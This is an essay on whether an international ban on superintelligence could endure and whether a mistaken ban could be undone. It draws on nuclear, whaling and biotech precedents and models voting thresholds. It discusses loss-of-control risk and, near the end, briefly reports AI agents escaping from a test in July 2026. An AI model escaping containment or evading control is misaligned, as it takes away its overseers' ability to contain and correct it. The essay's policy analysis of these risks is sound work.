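Germany went ahead with its nuclear phase-out even though Japan had restarted its reactors. One country's return to nuclear power does very little harm to others, apart from a small risk that an accident will spread radiation across a border.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe that such a system would endanger everybody, wherever it was built. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that a company can generally get around a local ban on a technology by moving. If the supporters are right about the danger, the ban has to hold everywhere at once, and it fails as soon as one participant breaks it.

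A ban on superintelligence would have to be kept by everyone able to build it. Suppose five companies or governments could, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping to the ban in any given year. Each then has about a 67 percent chance of keeping to it for forty years (0.99^40), but the chance that all five do is only about 13 percent (0.99^200). If each were 99.9 percent reliable, the chance for all five would be about 82 percent. These figures are rough because they treat the decisions as independent, whereas a government that sees others comply is more likely to comply itself. Still, the forty years that the stigma on nuclear power lasted are a poor guide to how long a ban on superintelligence would last, because that stigma survived in some countries while dozens of others broke or ignored it.

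It also explains why the draft treaty denies advanced chips to countries that don't join. *Keep the Future Human* says the only known way to make powerful general AI is to run massive computations, so few organisations can make it now. As chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation, more will be able to, and the ban will become harder to keep.

Self-interest doesn't always favour breaking a ban. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that it could lead countries to a moratorium. A simple model shows how that could happen. Let V be the value to a government of having the first superintelligence, provided it can control it. Let D be the harm it suffers if control fails, and p the probability of that. If everyone else is obeying the ban, breaking it pays only if

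(1 − p)V > pD, which is the same as p < V / (V + D).

A government that thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should keep to the ban whenever it puts the chance of losing control above 10 percent. An estimate that high is plausible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10 percent.

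A government that prefers a ban may still break it if it thinks a rival is building superintelligence in secret. It would face the danger either way, and by holding back it would only lose its chance of winning. Two governments that both prefer the ban could therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other. How long the ban lasts would depend on how long governments believe that superintelligence is likely to escape control and that nobody else is building it. An experiment that seemed to show a very capable system under reliable control could quickly undermine the first belief, even if the experiment was flawed.

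### The rule against using nuclear weapons

The rule against using nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison than the stigma on reactors. It forbids one act and leaves the underlying technology in use, as a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI in use. It has also lasted. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article, "The Nuclear Taboo", that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. It did not use them against North Vietnam or, in 1991, against Iraq, though neither country had nuclear weapons. She concluded that American leaders had come to regard nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that public revulsion restrained those who had not.

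Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, give the taboo less weight. In their view, nuclear weapons would rarely have been useful in these wars. Ordinary bombs could destroy nearly all the targets, North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and a nuclear strike might have encouraged other countries to build nuclear weapons of their own.

Public opinion gives the realists some support. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill large numbers of civilians in an Iranian city, if it spared 20,000 American soldiers in an imaginary war with Iran. If so many people would abandon the taboo on using nuclear weapons in a bad enough war, it may have survived in large part because no nuclear power has fought such a war since 1945. Leaders and military planners may hold to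 the taboo more firmly than the public does, but surveys of the public can't show that.

The comparison between the taboo on using nuclear weapons and one on superintelligence has two weaknesses. It might be possible to hide a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion. The nuclear taboo also lets countries own the weapons, as nine do, whereas with superintelligence the feared act is building it. The better parallel is therefore the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It has been fairly successful, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside it. Even one such exception would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

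Superintelligence may in another way be easier to prohibit than nuclear weapons. A government decides when to use its bombs, but Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, outside anyone's control. A leader who believed this would expect to gain nothing from building one. Nuclear weapons have always offered their owners something, so the taboo on them has had to overcome a temptation that a taboo on superintelligence might not face. But a leader who thinks her own engineers can keep control would be more tempted by superintelligence than by any bomb.

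### How rules between countries weaken

Scholars of international norms disagree about how easily norms die. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, study cases in which challengers eliminated a strong norm. They find that when a norm isn't part of an international negotiating system, countries challenge it by simply breaking it. In earlier work, they counted the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare as a norm that had died.

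The rule protecting merchant crews from submarine attacks collapsed because of competition. By 1936 the main naval powers had agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over German submarine attacks on merchant ships. Yet within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning. Japan depended on shipping, and a submarine that surfaced to rescue a crew risked being sunk.

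In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe held large stocks of poison gas but almost never used it on the battlefield, while navies broke the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. Both rules were in treaties, and both were tested by the same desperate war. A realist would say the gas rule survived because each side could retaliate and gas would not have decided the war, whereas the submarine rule was a serious handicap. Someone who thinks norms constrain states could point to the widespread horror of gas after the First World War. Either view can explain why gas was not used, but only the realist one easily explains why the submarine rule failed, since people had been horrified by submarine attacks too. On this evidence, a ban on superintelligence would be at serious risk in any war that either side thought superintelligence could win.

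*Why norms rarely die* argues, against Panke and Petersohn, that norms survive even when compliance drops, because countries reinterpret them and add exceptions. A taboo on superintelligence could survive in name this way after it had stopped preventing anything, because superintelligence would be easy to reinterpret. The use of a nuclear weapon is unmistakable, but AI improves by degrees, and a company could insist that its latest system fell just short of the definition. OpenAI has suggested basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A numerical threshold would be harder to dispute than a phrase like "exceeds humans in most fields", but a company could still build a dangerous system without crossing it.

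According to *Things we lost in the fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013), a norm often weakens when people keep arguing that it is wrong, but stays intact when they argue only about whether it applies to a particular case. A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues 2023), confirmed this, provided that disputes about application don't become permanent. In the book's recent cases, challengers turned against a norm itself when they thought the international institutions behind it were unfair, while in its historical cases it mattered how powerful the challengers were.

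By these standards, a ban on superintelligence would start out weak. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Amodei thinks stopping development is undesirable. So both reject the ban itself, and few people have more power over whether it succeeds. A treaty that reserves advanced chips for its members would also look unfair to countries outside it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets conditions for lifting its proposed ban, which might help a taboo last. Someone who thinks superintelligence has become safe can argue that the conditions have been met, but they would have to attack the ban itself if it were permanent. The obvious risk is that a company will claim too early that it has met the conditions.

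One of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's cases, the ban on commercial whaling, shows that a contested rule can last. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982 and planned to review it by 1990. Norway resumed whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. The ban is still in force, and most countries obey it. But whaling by one country doesn't endanger people in another, so other countries could keep the ban without worrying about who was breaking it.

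Breaches can even strengthen a norm. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) shows how international institutions developed the prohibition of torture through their responses to violations. Small breaches, such as an illegally large training run that inspectors caught in time, could strengthen a ban on superintelligence in the same way. But if the ban's supporters are right about the consequences of building a superintelligence, there would be no chance to strengthen the ban after someone built one.

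### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies made several promises of restraint, and some cost money to keep. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, after the summer's accidents, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, at what it called "a real competitive cost". In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

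These steps are small. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter wait to the pressure of the race. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days.

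The two companies also kept releasing their most advanced models. Anthropic released two in November, the month it first sold shares to the public, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

The argument that norms are starting to constrain AI companies rests on how much they give up by delaying. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic's six-week delay could use up a large part of a lead. Anthropic said no incident had forced the delay. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and asked every leading laboratory to promise the same. Such a promise is easy to make, but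 employees and journalists can hold the company to it.

Amodei also describes how a standard can spread among rivals. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set this example, and is thereby encouraging others to race. His objection seems right when applied to a taboo. The method can spread better safety practices, but a company that is building superintelligence can't use it to spread a rule against building superintelligence.

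How long a taboo lasts may depend more on AI companies' employees than on their executives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and several researchers at other laboratories publicly agreed with him. Experts were mostly comfortable with nuclear power while the public was afraid of it, whereas some of the people who know how to build superintelligence are among the most frightened. A developer who wanted to break a ban would need to hire people like them. That would make the taboo more durable than the nuclear stigma, provided the fear is common among researchers and those who feel it can't easily be replaced.

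On this record, voluntary restraint by individual companies will probably last only until a rival pulls clearly ahead, which could happen within months. Both companies seem to expect this, since OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't lose out, and Amodei wants legislation. A national law would last longer, but a later Congress could repeal it, and it would not bind China. An agreement between the United States and China that each could verify might last for decades, as the nuclear rules have. But both governments would have to go on believing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, even as their companies kept producing better AI without disaster.

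## Whether an overbroad AI taboo could be corrected

A taboo on superintelligence could last for decades and still be a mistake, for example if researchers learned to build such a system safely while governments kept the ban in force. The taboo might also become overbroad if a rule against uncontrollable superintelligence came to discredit ordinary AI, such as software that translates letters or looks for tumours in scans. The recovery of nuclear power suggests that people could correct the stigma on ordinary AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they could correct a mistaken ban on superintelligence.

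### The fear of a permanent freeze

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to make superintelligence a serious worry. In November 2023 he told the British magazine UnHerd that the worry might go too far. He said AI could become "so stigmatised that it just becomes impossible for anybody to say anything positive", and that people might then never develop its advanced forms. He called this a permafrost. He thought it unlikely and still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time.

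Bostrom fears a permafrost partly because other dangerous technologies may arrive anyway. If advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology come first, humanity must survive both and then AI. If AI comes first and goes well, he expects it to deal with the other two. If each carries a 10 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all three in turn is about 73 percent (0.9³), compared with 90 percent if AI comes first.

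Different numbers give the opposite result. Suppose AI carries a 30 percent risk today and the other two technologies carry 3 percent each. Building AI now gives a 70 percent chance of survival. If a delay let researchers cut that risk to 10 percent, the chance of surviving all three would be about 85 percent. Delay is worth it if AI is much more dangerous than the other two and the extra time makes it safer. Bostrom agrees that people need some time to prepare.

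Some of the strongest supporters of a ban also think a permanent ban would be terrible. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. He said the institute's leaders believed that never building AI as capable as people would be the worst catastrophe in history. But he thought an underreaction was far more likely than an overreaction and would do far more harm. Three years later, no country has banned superintelligence, so he has been right so far about which was more likely.

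### How a ban could spread to ordinary AI

A law can be overbroad from the start. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start at 10^25 calculations, and training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice that many. The pause would therefore stop successors to the chatbots people use for homework as well as anything close to superintelligence. The bill's supporters could reply that nobody knows in advance which large training run will produce a dangerous system. That is a fair reason to make the pause broader than the ban, but a broader pause would also hold back ordinary AI.

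A stigma can also spread without any law, as dread of nuclear weapons spread to reactors. Doctors dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging partly because it worried patients, although the scan involves no radioactivity. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) repeats the industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". If governments told people that one kind of AI could kill everyone, some might also trust a tumour-finding program less. But many people who dislike reactors accept X-rays, which obviously benefit the patient.

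An AI disaster could do more damage to ordinary AI than a ban would. An article in Just Security, an American site on law and national security, warned that a single large accident, "AI's Chernobyl moment", could destroy public trust and stall innovation. The article opposed plans to cut the government's AI Safety Institute for that reason. On this view, restricting the most dangerous systems protects public trust in the rest.

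### Opposite lessons from nuclear power

People who compare AI with nuclear power disagree about what the comparison shows. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the failure to build reactors on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He blamed the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against a possible harm before scientists are certain of it, and claimed that it was invented to stop nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, also wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he called such preventable deaths a form of murder.

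Other articles make the same comparison. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They're Going Too Far* compares the lasting freeze on AI that Bostrom worries about to half a century of opposition to nuclear power. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* argues that state governments froze the nuclear industry to satisfy "fears and doomsday fantasies".

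Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more careful case. In its *Weekend Interview*, he says Americans "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence and compares limits on computing power to the overregulation of reactors. "Out of existence" is an exaggeration, since reactors still make nearly a fifth of American electricity. But he accepts precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

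Losing control of a superintelligence would be irreversible and catastrophic, but the danger is not yet tangible, and even many people who fear it don't call it highly probable. A ban would therefore probably fail Thierer's test, but the test seems too strict for harms this large. Aviation regulators ground aircraft over faults that would very rarely cause a crash. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, points out in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that such rules have kept flying extremely safe. Flying is also popular and cheap, so strict safety rules don't always destroy an industry. Marcus also notes that Andreessen praises nuclear power without mentioning nuclear war.

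The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) disputes that nuclear power was the great missed opportunity. He writes that new reactors barely replaced the ones that closed, while solar power grew until the world was adding about 400 gigawatts a year, almost the capacity of all existing reactors. Because panels produce nothing at night, a year's new panels generate only about as much electricity as 70 gigawatts of reactors. That is still many times what the nuclear industry adds in a year, and the cost of panels has plummeted.

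People who want to slow AI down use nuclear power as an encouraging example. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) disputes the belief that nobody can stop a valuable technology. It lists several that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. AI Impacts, the research group Grace founded, later studied the nuclear case in detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, concludes that political decisions can determine whether people use a technology, and that some countries give up billions of dollars a year to avoid reactors.

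Heninger estimated what the United States gives up by not using more nuclear power, assuming that under better regulation it could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, Americans would save $16 billion a year, or 4 percent of what they spend on electricity. The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If reactors replaced gas instead, there would be almost no direct saving, and about 2,000 deaths a year would be prevented. Since gas has taken over much of coal's share, Americans have less to gain from nuclear power than the coal figures suggest.

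France makes most of its electricity from reactors, and China is building dozens, so nuclear power shows only that some countries can refuse a technology that others use. A ban on superintelligence would need much broader refusal. Human cloning is a better example for Grace, because scientists barely pursue it anywhere. But no government expects cloning to give it an advantage over its rivals.

Andreessen and Grace both assume that fear held nuclear power back. If high building costs were the main obstacle, at least in recent decades, both arguments are weaker. In that case, less precaution would not have produced many more reactors, and the companies that didn't build them were not resisting much temptation, because they had little to gain.

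### Four conditions for correcting a mistake

The nuclear reversal could be reassuring about AI. Countries began to correct an excessive stigma, though late and after it had caused deaths and a loss of skills. They did so because people could see the error, somebody gained by correcting it, parliaments and regulators had the power to lift the restrictions, and enough of the industry survived to restart old reactors and build new ones. If AI meets the same four conditions, a mistaken taboo would be harmful but temporary.

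For nuclear power, the evidence against the stigma came from countries that didn't join in. Reactors kept running in France, the United States and elsewhere while other countries closed theirs, so by the early 2020s anyone could compare decades of nuclear accidents and deaths with those from coal. A national ban on AI would not stop development elsewhere either, and Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules may drive it to places with less oversight.

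A worldwide ban on a system nobody has built would leave no record of how that system performs. While the ban holds, someone who believes superintelligence would kill everyone and someone who believes it would be harmless both expect nothing to happen. Forty uneventful years would be equally likely under either belief, so they would not be evidence for one over the other, and the ban could look like a complete success even if it had been unnecessary.

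Medicine has had a similar problem. Grace notes that from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Banning trials prevents researchers from gathering the evidence that could show the ban is unnecessary.

Researchers could get some evidence about superintelligence by testing whether their methods of controlling weaker AI systems keep working as those systems improve. But Bostrom points out that a method also has to work once the system is smarter than the people checking it, and researchers might have to get that right on the first try.

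A stigma on ordinary AI would be much easier to recognise as a mistake. More than a billion people use AI, and someone who has had a chatbot explain a medical letter knows that AI helped her. Nuclear power never had this advantage, because people can't tell its electricity from any other. But personal experience may not be enough. In the ABC News poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, though more thought it was bad for society than thought it was good. People also wouldn't notice the absence of improvements that companies never released.

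AI companies would have an enormous interest in lifting a ban on superintelligence whether or not the ban was necessary, so governments could not tell from their lobbying whether it was a mistake. *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the American government is using a supposed AI race with China to discard nuclear safety standards. If so, the people who gain from correcting excessive caution about nuclear power are already pushing for too little. This matters less with ordinary AI, since loosening restrictions too far would usually do damage that people could notice and repair.

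**Power to lift the rule.** Congress could repeal an American ban, but an international ban would need an agreed procedure for ending it. A commenter on Grace's 2026 post *AI pause the case for ASAP* cited nuclear power to argue that a pause would become permanent, because a regulator whose only job is to prevent accidents has no reason ever to permit anything. Japan's new regulator is a counterexample, since it has cleared reactors to restart and lifted its own ban on the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. But people blame regulators for accidents they allowed and seldom for benefits they prevented, so the commenter is right about the incentive. It would be stronger with superintelligence, because an official who wrongly approved it might be unable to correct the mistake.

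People can abandon a stigma on ordinary AI without official permission, though no official can lift it for them. Where the stigma has produced laws, legislatures can repeal them one at a time and observe the effects.

Countries that stopped building reactors lost the welders, inspectors and suppliers they needed to build more. A narrow ban on superintelligence would leave chip factories and AI companies in business, and researchers would keep their skills. The danger would be that companies moved too quickly after the ban ended, because chips and methods would have improved in the meantime. A broad ban, especially one that closed chip factories, would be more expensive and also harder to correct, because it would cause the same loss of skills as a nuclear phase-out.

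### Rules that are easier to correct

The most direct way to keep a ban from being too broad is to define it narrowly. Lawmakers could prohibit systems that nobody can reliably shut down and exempt any system below a stated level of ability, regardless of how much computation its training took. This would also protect the ban's reputation. Another commenter on Grace's post warned that a pause imposed while the risk was low could make people less willing to accept a later one. But narrow definitions are easier to evade.

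Setting a review date does little to correct an overbroad restriction unless someone has to make a decision on that date. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its seven oldest reactors for three months while it checked their safety. None of them restarted, and that summer parliament voted for a full phase-out. The whaling ban has also outlasted its planned review.

A sunset clause forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a rule, because the rule ends unless they renew it. Such a clause would suit broad restrictions on ordinary AI, where a lapse would do limited harm. It would be reckless in the ban on superintelligence, because a deadlocked Congress could end the ban by failing to vote.

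Written conditions for lifting a ban give people something to work towards. The October 2025 statement sets two conditions, but does not define how many scientists must agree, or on what evidence. The best example of conditions that worked is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes between organisms. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, they agreed to replace the halt with safety measures, which were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them as experiments failed to produce the harms people had feared.

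The Asilomar biologists could lift their own halt because they could do the feared experiments on a small scale, in sealed laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside. Nobody yet knows how to contain a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents, which were much less capable, escaped from a test in July 2026. Conditions like Asilomar's would work for AI that people can contain, but for anything stronger they would have to include a way to contain it.

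Allowing safety research would help people find out whether they could meet the conditions. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser civilisation would hold back advanced AI even though delay deprives people alive today of the benefits of safe superintelligence. The delay is easier to justify if researchers use it to make advanced AI safe.

### Easy to lift, easy to break

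One objection to making a ban easy to lift is that countries could also break it more easily. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Without the right to leave, though, some countries might never have signed, and others might have cheated in secret.

The same problem arises when everyone obeys the rules. Suppose nine governments have banned superintelligence, and each votes independently once a year on whether to lift the ban. While superintelligence is still uncontrollable, each government has a 30 percent chance of voting to lift it, because a company may have lobbied well or a flawed experiment may look convincing. Once researchers can control superintelligence, the chance rises only to 60 percent, because some governments are still afraid. These figures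 are invented to illustrate how the number of votes required affects the risks of lifting the ban too early and keeping it too long.

| Votes needed to lift the ban | Chance of lifting it too early within 20 years | Average wait once superintelligence is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 88% | 1.4 years |
| 7 of 9 | 8% | 4 years |
| 8 of 9 | 0.9% | 14 years |
| 9 of 9 | 0.04% | 99 years |

A simple majority would correct a mistaken ban quickly, but would almost certainly lift a necessary one too early. Under unanimity, a mistaken ban would last about a century. Voting less often doesn't solve the problem. If the governments needed seven votes and voted every five years, the chance of lifting the ban too early would fall from 8 percent to about 2 percent, but the average wait would grow to about 22 years.

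The best rule depends on how many deaths each error would cause. Suppose that superintelligence becomes safe to build after 20 years, that building it earlier would kill all 8 billion people, and that a safe version would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Requiring seven votes leads to about 700 million expected deaths, nearly all from lifting the ban too early. Requiring eight leads to about 150 million, and requiring unanimity leads to about 600 million, nearly all from waiting. Eight votes would still be best even if superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths. On these assumptions, a fairly strict ban saves far more people than it kills through delay, though Andreessen is right that delay kills people.

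The model's assumption that governments vote independently is too optimistic. A single impressive demonstration, or a rumour that a rival is cheating, could sway all nine at once. If they always voted the same way, the number of votes required would make no difference, and the ban would have a 30 percent chance each year of ending too early.

Better evidence makes it less likely that a ban is lifted too early or kept too long. If safety research cut the chance of a mistaken vote from 30 to 10 percent and raised the chance of a correct one from 60 to 80, a rule requiring seven votes would almost never lift the ban too early, and the average wait would fall to about 16 months.

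But the research needs an exemption from the ban, and an exemption can be abused. A laboratory that studies how to control very capable systems needs access to them, and it may learn how to build stronger ones. If governments allow research only on systems well below superintelligence, the exemption is safer, but the results are weaker evidence of whether anyone could control superintelligence.
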